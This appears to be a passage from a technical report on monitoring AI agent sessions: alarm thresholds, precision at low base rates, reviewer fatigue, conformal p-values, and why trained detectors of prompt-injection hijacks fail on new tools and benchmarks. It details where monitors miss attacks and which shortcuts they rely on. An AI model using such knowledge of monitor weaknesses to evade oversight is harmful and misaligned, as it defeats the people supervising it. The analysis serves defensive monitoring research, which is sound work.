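With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be under 2% for detecting severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, but about 90% for detecting all overselling, however mild, in traffic like SWE-chat's. In practice, recall and the false-alarm rate would change with how severe a case must be to count. Mild cases would likely cause many of the false alarms in a detector for severe ones, and in SWE-chat mild monitor evasion is nearly seven times as common as severe.

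### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds, including those that no company would use. Any threshold that keeps the fleet below 200 false alarms a day has a false positive rate below 2%, and that part of the ROC curve contributes at most 0.02 to the AUROC.

Two imaginary detectors show how a higher AUROC can come with far more false alarms. Detector A gives 18 of the 20 harmful sessions higher scores than any harmless session and scores the other two at random, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B gives its highest scores to 200 harmless sessions and ranks all 20 harmful ones directly below them. Each harmful session therefore outscores 98% of harmless sessions, so B's AUROC is 0.98. Yet A can catch 18 harmful sessions a day with no false alarms, while B raises 200 false alarms before it catches any. GPT-4.1 nano behaved almost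 like B in OpenAI's test of prompted reviewers.

Suppose one detector is better at low thresholds and another at high ones. If the operator knows which side of the crossing point the real costs fall on, a measure that averages over all possible costs is "worthless", according to a source quoted in *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006).

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The fleet's detector has 55% precision at 60% recall and 8% at 90% recall. Detector A stays at 100% precision up to 90% recall, and detector B never exceeds 9% precision. Random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate of 0.2%.

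Precision depends on the base rate, so the curve is realistic only if the share of harmful sessions in the test set is close to the share in use. If half the test sessions were harmful, the loose and strict thresholds would have precisions of 98% and 99.8%, and the choice between them would seem to matter only for recall. The remedy is to measure R and F at each threshold and recalculate precision with the base rate expected in use.

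### A threshold from costs

If the company can put a price on its mistakes, it can derive a threshold from them. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the session has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pC_M. Flagging is cheaper when

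pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, or p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a false alarm costs £20 of an analyst's time and a miss costs £5,000, the company should review any session whose probability of being harmful is at least 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4%. This threshold is about twice the average session's probability, but nearly all sessions close to it will still be harmless.

At these prices, the fleet's loose threshold costs £4,000 a day in false alarms and £10,000 in misses, while the strict one costs £200 and £40,000. If a miss cost only £500, the strict threshold would be slightly cheaper, at £4,200 a day against £5,000. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one prevents six misses but adds 190 false alarms, so it saves money whenever a miss costs more than about 32 times as much as a false alarm. A precision of 8% can therefore be acceptable when the harm is serious.

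C_M should include only the damage that an alarm could still prevent, which is less if the monitor scores sessions only after they end. The company should also subtract the cost of the analyst time that a true alarm takes, because it doesn't spend that time when it misses the session.

The rule needs p to be a real probability, so the base-rate correction described earlier has to come first. scikit-learn attaches a similar condition to its own example, in which a bank screens loan applicants. The threshold can come straight from the costs only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the data are representative. (Its example puts the threshold at 1/5 for costs of 1 and 5, where the formula gives 1/6.)

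A company can also build the costs into training and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan shows, with a proof, how to change the proportion of harmless examples to do this, and weighting the examples has the same effect. If the training sessions contain a realistic mix of harmful and harmless ones, setting the weight w₊ on the harmful ones to C_M / C_F makes a well-fitted detector output 0.5 where the two expected costs are equal.

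How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks the tool calls of the company's coding agent before they run. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm results in a single retry. The monitor involves a person only after it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session.

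Because such a false alarm does little harm, the threshold can be low, but only up to a point. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When Anthropic added a slower check of the calls it flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 100 calls would have a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block at the 0.4% rate, and would almost certainly have several at 8.5%. The miss rates are rough because they come from 52 real cases.

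### A threshold from reviewers' time

Many teams set the threshold by how many alarms they can review. They rank the day's sessions by score and review from the top until time runs out. The fleet's loose threshold produces 218 alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 55 hours, enough work for seven people. The strict threshold produces 22 alarms a day, which one person can review in five and a half hours. The 5% false-alarm rate that METR's staff could handle during an evaluation would produce 500 false alarms a day in this fleet.

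A capacity-based threshold doesn't require prices or accurate probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters. But it takes the number of reviewers as given. A company with one analyst would choose the strict threshold, and if each miss costs £5,000, it would lose £30,000 a day to save £3,800 in false alarms. Calculating the cost-based threshold as well would show that the company should hire more reviewers.

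A fixed quota also works badly during a surge in harmful sessions. If an attacker hijacked 200 sessions in one day, the strict threshold would produce about 120 true alarms, and the analyst could tell from the count alone that something was wrong. An analyst who always read the top 22 sessions would miss most of the hijacked ones and would have to infer the size of the attack from how many of those 22 were harmful.

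Besides raising the threshold, a team can shorten the queue by correcting the detector where false alarms are concentrated. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied the alarms of a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The centre's detection system had about 290,000 rules. Staff treated some 9,000 of them as background information, in some cases because they raised so many false alarms. Only 791 of the others fired during the study, and a minority of those caused much of the needless work. An agent monitor's false alarms may also be concentrated, for example in one tool or one department whose ordinary sessions score high. Correcting the detector for those sessions would reduce false alarms without lowering recall elsewhere.

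The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time before the operator responds, because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. In the fleet, one alarm at the loose threshold means an 8% probability of harm. If alarms were independent, a second one about the same session would multiply the odds by 45 again and raise the probability to 80%, but alarms from one detector are seldom independent. Waiting also gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

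### Alert fatigue

These calculations assume that a reviewer judges the two-hundredth alarm as well as the first. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alarms because they receive too many, especially uninformative ones. Axelsson believed that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false, but had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

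In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) later asked 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to judge 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. False alarms made up 50% of the set for one group and 86% for the other. The paper calls this share the false-alarm rate, and this report calls it one minus precision. The fleet's strict and loose thresholds, where 45% and 92% of alarms are false, are not far from these two conditions.

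| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were right | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes for the task | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The second group worked more slowly and escalated many more harmless cases, but it did not miss significantly more attacks. One participant in that group reported escalating doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. However, the session lasted about an hour, which is too short to show the effects of months of false alarms. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as such emails became rarer, and suggest that recall may suffer only when true alarms are very scarce.

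Evidence from people who supervise agents is more discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were in a study and had none of their own data at risk, which may have made them careless, but low stakes alone would not explain the decline within a session. Anthropic was also making the case for an automatic monitor, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Part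 of that gap must arise because most commands are safe, but it is also consistent with people reading occasional requests more carefully than constant ones.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue, overload and growing familiarity with an alert. It analysed more than a million reminders that a medical records system had shown to 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But they did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, as they would have if familiarity were the cause. The clinicians being compared differed in other ways too, so the study can't prove that the extra reminders lowered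 acceptance, but it suggests that a monitor should combine multiple flags on one session into a single alarm.

Security analysts disagree about how serious false alarms are. In a survey of 20 practitioners reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. Kokulu and colleagues, cited in that paper, had found that practitioners did not regard them as a major issue. The paper's interviews with 21 practitioners suggested a reason for the confusion, which is that many so-called false positives were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected something that the organisation had good reason to allow. An example would be an alarm about payroll data going to the company's own payroll bureau. Raising the threshold does little about such alarms, because their scores can be as high as those of real attacks. A list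 of approved recipients would remove them.

In 2013, thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection system had flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of alarms may have played a part.

Reviewers can also make the right decision without being able to justify it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification.

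The combined recall of the detector and its reviewers is what matters for the fleet. If reviewers recognised 90% of the true alarms in a queue of 22 but only 60% in a queue of 218, both thresholds would yield about 11 confirmed catches a day, but the looser one would take about ten times as much work. Layman and Roden's results suggest a much smaller drop in recognition, while Anthropic's suggest a large one is possible. A company can measure the drop among its own reviewers by slipping known harmful sessions into the queue and counting how many they recognise.

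### Conformal p-values

A company with no labelled harmful sessions can't estimate recall or precision, but it can still limit its false alarms. Setting θ at a high percentile of the scores of ordinary sessions, as described earlier, does this approximately. Conformal p-values turn the approximation into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain the method, which works with any detector:

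1. Train the detector on one set of ordinary sessions.
2. Score n other ordinary sessions, called the calibration sample.
3. Give each new session τ the p-value u(τ) = (1 + k) / (n + 1), where k is the number of calibration sessions that score at least as high as τ.
4. Raise an alarm if u(τ) is at or below a chosen limit α.

If the new session is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration sample, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all n + 1 sessions, so the chance that u(τ) is at or below α is at most α. With 999 calibration sessions and α at 0.1%, the monitor flags only sessions that outscore all 999, and the expected number of false alarms across the fleet is about ten a day. With 99 calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm with α at 0.1%.

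The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. The company has only one, and its false-alarm rate with that sample may be higher than α. With 999 sessions and α at 0.1%, there is about a 14% chance that the highest calibration score is low enough to give a false-alarm rate above 0.2%, which would mean more than 20 false alarms a day for as long as the company used that sample. With 99,999 sessions, ten days of the fleet's traffic, the company would probably average between 8 and 12 false alarms a day. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a company's own sample with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their experiments show that stronger guarantees can mean catching fewer anomalies.

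The company can also use these p-values to limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, keeps that share to at most q on average. The company chooses q, sorts the day's N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most qk/N, and flags the k sessions with the smallest p-values. With q at 50%, the fleet's strict threshold meets this condition, because its 22 alarms have p-values up to about 0.001 and the limit is 0.5 × 22 / 10,000 = 0.0011. The loose threshold does not, because its 218 alarms have p-values up to 0.02 and the limit is about 0.011. The procedure needs all the day's scores at once, so it suits an overnight review better than a monitor that must stop a tool call.

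Limiting the false alarm rate to α does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any harmful sessions. A detector that scored sessions at random would meet the same limit, with a recall equal to α.

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration sessions and a new harmless session would be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same unchanging source meet this condition. Sessions from a test environment may not meet it if real users make stranger requests. Harmful sessions hidden in the calibration sample can also set the alarm threshold too high. If two of the 999 were unnoticed hijacks with very high scores, a new session would have to score higher than both to raise an alarm, and the monitor would miss most similar attacks.

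Drift also breaks the condition. Suppose the company calibrates in June and gives its agents a browser in July. Ordinary sessions become longer and less predictable, and 5% of them now score higher than every session in the June sample. The fleet would have 500 false alarms a day instead of ten. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, cites extensions for when the mix of inputs shifts. These give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common, but the June sample contains no browser sessions to weight. The company would need to collect some and calibrate again. Until then, it would see more alarms but could not tell from the p-values alone whether its agents had changed or somebody had begun to attack them.

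## Why labelled detectors that test well fail in use

A change in ordinary traffic can make any detector's threshold unsuitable, but supervised detectors often have an earlier problem in how they were tested. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including TraceAegis, TrajAD, Trajectory Guard and DriftNet. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. A detector that flagged every sample in the 86% set would have a precision of 86%. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks, and six did not test on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches and may have missed some detectors.

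Abbasi and colleagues then trained five detectors of their own and tested them under harder conditions:

- a behavioural detector, which is a logistic regression on the ten features described in the first section, such as the number of calls and the length of the results;
- a combined detector, which adds counts of how often the agent called each tool;
- a sequence detector, the recurrent network from the first section, which reads the tool names in order together with the ten features;
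- a step-embedding detector, which is their own rebuilt version of DriftNet;
- a full-text detector, which weighs the words and word pairs in every step, including any planted text.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, the prompted reviewer that reads the agent's calls but not their results.

The sessions came from two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift's sessions cover five domains, such as email and banking, that share no tools. AgentDojo runs real models in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. According to NIST, the US standards agency, an agent in AgentDojo counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs of five models, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

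### Rare attacks and hard negatives

About half of AgentDrift's test sessions contain a successful attack. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of these sessions and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, the detector would flag about 154 of those and 1,880 harmless ones in every 10,000 sessions, so 7.6% of its alarms would be true. If 0.1% did, about one alarm in 250 would be true.

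Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector sees. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, the harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The 7.6% figure reflects the test set's mix of the two. A company can't apply a published precision to its own agents without knowing how often their legitimate work resembles an attack. Hard negatives would probably be more common in a department that often pays new suppliers than in one that schedules meetings.

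Two detectors seemed to avoid this problem on a test set written by the same language model that wrote their training set. The step-embedding detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The full-text detector had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions.

### Random splits and repeated tasks

Researchers commonly hold out a random part of their labelled sessions for testing. Sessions of the same task then end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector can score well by recognising the task. Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* measured this effect on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks. The table compares a random split with one in which no task appears in both sets.

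| What the detector reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the arguments, length of results | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Tasks in RAS-Eval use different tools, so the tool names help to identify the task. Zavrak concludes that the detector in the first row had mostly memorised which tools went with which tasks. The score of the detector that read content fell less, but it may still be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so this detector may partly have recognised that model's style.

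Abbasi and colleagues found no such inflation in AgentDrift. A detector using only tool counts scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the standard split. When they tested detectors on invented worlds of users and companies that were not used in training, AUROC did not clearly fall in any of 25 comparisons. Their result probably differs from Zavrak's because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so a new task doesn't introduce new tools.

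### Tool coverage

To measure how many tools are new, Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as

κ = (test calls to tools seen in training) / (all test calls),

where "seen in training" means that the tool appears in the harmless training sessions. For example, suppose the company from the invoice example replaces its mail program, and the new one has different tool names. Of the five calls in the invoice session, only the payment would use a familiar tool, and coverage for that session would be 20%.

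The researchers lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test sessions. Everything else stayed the same.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
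| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The sequence detector was better than the combined one, and the combined one better than the behavioural one, when every tool was known, but this order was reversed when none were. The order changed between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the combined detector had fallen to 0.825, the same as the behavioural detector, so knowing some of the tools no longer helped it. A company that chose its detector using a test with full coverage could therefore choose the worst one for an agent whose tools were mostly new.

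The arithmetic of the combined detector shows what goes wrong. Its score, before conversion to a probability, is the log-odds

g = β_T·z_T + β_B·z_B + b,

where z_T holds the tool counts and z_B the ten behavioural features. Both are standardised, which means that the detector subtracts the training average from each number and divides by the standard deviation. When a session contains no known tool, every count is zero. Standardising turns those zeros into a fixed list of negative numbers, c, and the score becomes

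g = β_B·z_B + (β_T·c + b).

The part in brackets is the same for every such session. When Abbasi and colleagues held out an entire domain, β_T·c was between 1.65 and 1.90, depending on the domain. This term is zero for an average training session, so in the held-out domain it multiplies the odds of harm by between five and seven. A session that would otherwise have scored 30% scores about 70%, which is why so many harmless sessions crossed the threshold.

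Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the order of the sessions, so the ranking depended only on the weights β_B. The ranking got worse because training had fitted those weights to work alongside the tool counts. On their own, they ranked sessions less well than the weights of the behavioural detector, which was trained without tool counts.

The sequence detector has a similar fault. It represents new tools with an "unknown" token that never occurred in training, so the network never learned how to handle it. As a result, the log-odds the detector assigned to harmless sessions were on average 6.5 higher in held-out domains than in training domains, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700.

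### What dropout repairs

Dropout hides some of a model's inputs at random during training, so the model learns to work without them. For the sequence detector, Abbasi and colleagues replaced one tool name in five with the "unknown" token. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero.

This kept the sequence detector's false-alarm rate almost flat as coverage fell, without lowering its AUROC when all tools were known. The combined detector ranked sessions in held-out domains almost exactly as the behavioural detector did. But dropout can't replace the missing information. With no tools known, the sequence detector's AUROC was still lower than the behavioural detector's (0.794 against 0.830).

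Dropout also does not solve a wider problem with thresholds. The step-embedding detector has no untrained inputs, because its encoder can turn any tool name into numbers. When the researchers trained it on four domains and tested it on the fifth, it still ranked sessions well, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold no longer fitted. An operator could not have predicted whether the detector would raise more false alarms or miss more anomalies. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in coding, medical and web sessions, while its recall fell to 62% in email and 35% in banking.

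One possible remedy is to reset the threshold on unlabelled sessions from the new domain, so that the detector raises alarms as often as it did before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions, and the combined detector's false-alarm rate fell from between 50% and 72% to an average of between 22% and 31%. But in a later analysis that assumed a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks. Resetting the threshold limits how many alarms reviewers have to read, but it doesn't improve the detector's ranking of sessions. A company has to label some of its own sessions to find out whether the alarms are worth reading.

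These tests are severe because changing domain in AgentDrift replaces every tool. When the researchers instead held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one. The constant in the formula will affect any detector built this way, but how much it harms performance depends on the data.

### A different benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on the AgentDojo recordings. As a control, they also trained each design on AgentDojo and tested it on new AgentDojo user tasks. The figures are AUROCs.

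| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full-text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did better than guessing. At its training threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones. The full-text detector was nearly perfect on either benchmark when trained on it, but it flagged no AgentDojo sessions when trained on the other benchmark.

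The control rules out the simplest explanation, that AgentDojo hijacks leave no evidence these detectors can use. This is clearest for the sequence, step-embedding and full-text detectors. The behavioural detector scored only 0.741 even when trained on AgentDojo, so its features may be weak there. The combined detector scored 0.797, just below the 0.80 that the researchers required.

New tools explain at most part of the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%, but the step-embedding and full-text detectors had kept AUROCs of at least 0.90 in AgentDrift domains where every tool was new. The benchmarks also differ in who wrote the sessions, how the attacks work and what counts as a hijack, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

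The AgentDojo data also have weaknesses. They include few harmless sessions, and a 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked ones. The combined detector still scored only 0.486 when the models had equal shares in both groups, so the mix of models doesn't explain its failure. The choice of harmless sessions mattered more. When the researchers also counted sessions with unsuccessful attacks as harmless, the transferred detectors reached 0.57 to 0.65, because they gave many of these sessions lower scores than ordinary ones. The researchers also wrote most of the analysis plans for the trained detectors after seeing at least some of the results.

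A detector's performance may drop less on a new model than on a new benchmark. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a network trained to predict from an agent's trace whether its task will succeed. On sessions from a model absent from the training data, its AUROC averaged 0.795 when that data came from one other model and 0.835 when it came from two, compared with about 0.86 on models included in training. On benchmarks absent from the training data, it did no better than an untrained encoder, however much data it was trained on. Predicting success is a different task from detecting attacks, but the result suggests that adding sessions from more models won't help a detector work on new kinds of tasks.

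### Shortcut learning

A detector learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that separates the classes in its training data but is unrelated to the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Both benchmarks contain many such features.

A language model wrote the AgentDrift benchmark from separate instructions for each category of session, so the wording differs by category. The token "2026", for instance, occurs in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and 85% of those with a failed attack, but in only 5% of the hijacked sessions and none of the hard negatives. A detector can therefore use the date as evidence that a session was not hijacked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, who built the benchmark, also found that one invented outside domain appears in 28.9% of the planted texts and that 75.3% of the hard negatives mention the sum of $5,000. They recommend masking such details before testing a detector.

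Masking may not be enough to remove the differences in wording between categories. In separate tests, Abbasi and colleagues removed all the digits, masked details of the invented worlds, and replaced names. None of these changes moved the full-text detector's AUROC by more than 0.001, so the categories must also differ in many other words.

AgentDojo has a simpler shortcut. Five fixed strings from the attack templates occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those strings gives an AUROC of 0.998, slightly higher than the full-text detector's. But they also occur in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the search finds attacks whether or not the agent obeyed them. Neither the strings nor the wording typical of AgentDrift would help with sessions from other sources, which is probably much of the reason the full-text detector fails to transfer.

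Detectors that ignore words can learn shortcuts too. In AgentDrift, the behavioural detector relied most on the average length of the tools' results, and shorter results made a session look more suspicious. Even the harmless steps of hijacked sessions had short results, which suggests that the shortness came from the language model that wrote them rather than from the attack. In AgentDojo, hijacked sessions instead tended to have slightly longer results. An attacker can also partly influence some of the signals that still work when the tools change.

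A very simple detector can expose such shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath exposed them in AgentDojo with a detector built from position and text length. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.80–0.86, because the benchmark places its attacks at predictable moments. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, four similarly simple features separated attacked from clean steps perfectly when the attack was in text, while the probes scored only 0.71 and 0.77. One of the four was the amount of text the attack had added, which a real monitor wouldn't know, so the comparison exposes a fault in the test but doesn't provide a usable detector.

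Better training examples remove some shortcuts but may lower recall. Kale and Vishwanath trained a probe with extra harmless examples. In applications absent from training, it flagged a median of 6% of the clean twins at the default threshold, compared with 70% for the standard probe. But it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, without the usual formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of the standard probe's high recall must have come from flagging almost anything at that point in the conversation.

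### Leaving out whole datasets

Pooling many datasets might reduce the effect of any one dataset's quirks. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using probes that recognise malicious prompts and 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual test, cross-validation, splits the pooled prompts at random into fifths and tests on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. Fomin's stricter test leaves an entire dataset out of training, then tests the probe on it.

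With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the stricter test. Across four models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Performance on any one dataset was hard to predict. Probes on Llama detected 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a collection of planted instructions, while probes on a small Qwen model detected none.

Several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a probe can classify those prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was also large among datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, at 12.5 points of accuracy.

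Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the information that identifies a dataset. Their effects ranged from a 1.75-point drop to a 0.7-point gain. Removing the identifying information raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that this information overlaps with the signs of harm inside the model. Switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts had little effect, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

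These probes classified prompts rather than traces. Abbasi and colleagues measured larger losses between benchmarks, of 26 to 48 points of AUROC, but their test changed more things at once. A company with labelled sessions from several departments could adapt Fomin's method by leaving each department out of training in turn and testing the detector on that department's sessions.

### General-purpose models across benchmarks

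AlignmentCheck did transfer, although it was not trained on either benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. Precision here is calculated assuming that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

| Benchmark and model | AUROC | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Llama | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
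| AgentDojo, Claude | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Llama, nine in ten alarms would still be false. Claude did much better on AgentDojo, but its false-alarm rate there is based on about 15 false alarms in 392 harmless sessions, so its precision could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. The software also counts a refusal to judge as an alarm, and without Claude's refusals the false-alarm rate would have been 2.8%. On AgentDrift, Claude's precision was lower than Llama's. A good result on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to false alarms on another, even for a reviewer that needs no training.

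AlignmentCheck may transfer because it checks whether each action serves the user's request and isn't given the planted text or the length of the results. Abbasi and colleagues find this explanation plausible but did not test it directly. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo and may have adjusted them to suit that benchmark. AlignmentCheck also depends partly on tool names, since its AUROC on AgentDrift with Llama fell by 0.09 when the researchers hid them all.

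Other evidence favours models with broad training. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general-purpose models judged agent traces much better than existing guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. One likely reason is that many guard models had trained on single prompts and short conversations.

Further training doesn't have to remove this advantage. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained only on sessions from the OpenClaw agent. It was 86.4% accurate on ATBench, a collection of agent sessions in a different format, and caught 95.2% of the unsafe ones. The best of the smaller classifiers that Zavrak trained on ATBench itself had an AUROC of 0.784. The guard model started from a language model with eight billion parameters, which may be why the change of format affected it less than the small detectors trained on AgentDrift. Its published scores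 imply that it also flagged about a fifth of the safe sessions. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were unsafe, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

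## When unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour differ

A company can avoid the problem of changing benchmarks by training an unsupervised detector on its own sessions. But the detector measures how unusual a session is, and the company wants to know whether the session did harm. For the office agent, the table gives examples of sessions that are only unusual, only harmful, both, or neither.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
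|---|---|---|
| Usual | Pays the monthly printing bill and tells Dana | Marks invoices as checked without opening them, as it does most days |
| Unusual | Exports seven years of payments for the company's first tax audit | Mails the payroll file to a stranger |

The detector classifies the printing bill and the payroll file correctly, but it raises a false alarm about the tax audit and misses the unchecked invoices.

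A more accurate detector of the same kind would make the same mistakes. Suppose it measured perfectly how common each kind of session is and flagged the rarest 1% of the fleet's 10,000 daily sessions. If 12 of the 20 harmful sessions were among those 100, the other 88 alarms would be false and the detector would miss the other 8 harmful sessions. More training data couldn't improve these figures, because the detector already measures rarity without error.

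The best possible ranking would order sessions by p⁻(x) / p⁺(x), where p⁻ is the density of harmful behaviour and p⁺ is the density of normal behaviour. The unsupervised score −log p⁺(x) is guaranteed to give the same order only if p⁻(x) is constant, meaning that harmful sessions are spread evenly over everything an agent could do. Suppose audit exports and payroll emails to new addresses each make up 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions. If audit exports also make up 1 in 10,000 harmful sessions but payroll emails make up 1 in 10, the ratio is 1 for the export and 1,000 for the email, yet an unsupervised detector would give both the same score.

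### New tasks, new users and rare jobs

Much legitimate work is rare. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a security leader in healthcare describes an authorised user who might open the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that flags returns after a long absence would flag someone doing their job. Similar cases for an office agent include the annual accounts, a new employee's first requests and a merger.

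The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, shows how many such cases to expect. The chance that the next session will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past sessions that were the only one of their kind. If 3,000 of the company's 300,000 past sessions were the only one of their kind, about 1% of new sessions, or 100 a day, will be of a new kind. A detector that flagged all of them would produce more false alarms than one analyst could read. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides sessions into kinds, but the company can calculate it from unlabelled logs before deploying a detector.

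Language models can also mistake unusual behaviour for harmful behaviour. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models that searched system records for attacks flagged many harmless events. Their explanations suggested that they were very sensitive to odd names and high volumes of activity. Replacing a statistical detector with a prompted language model therefore doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake.

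### Why anomaly detection struggled in network security

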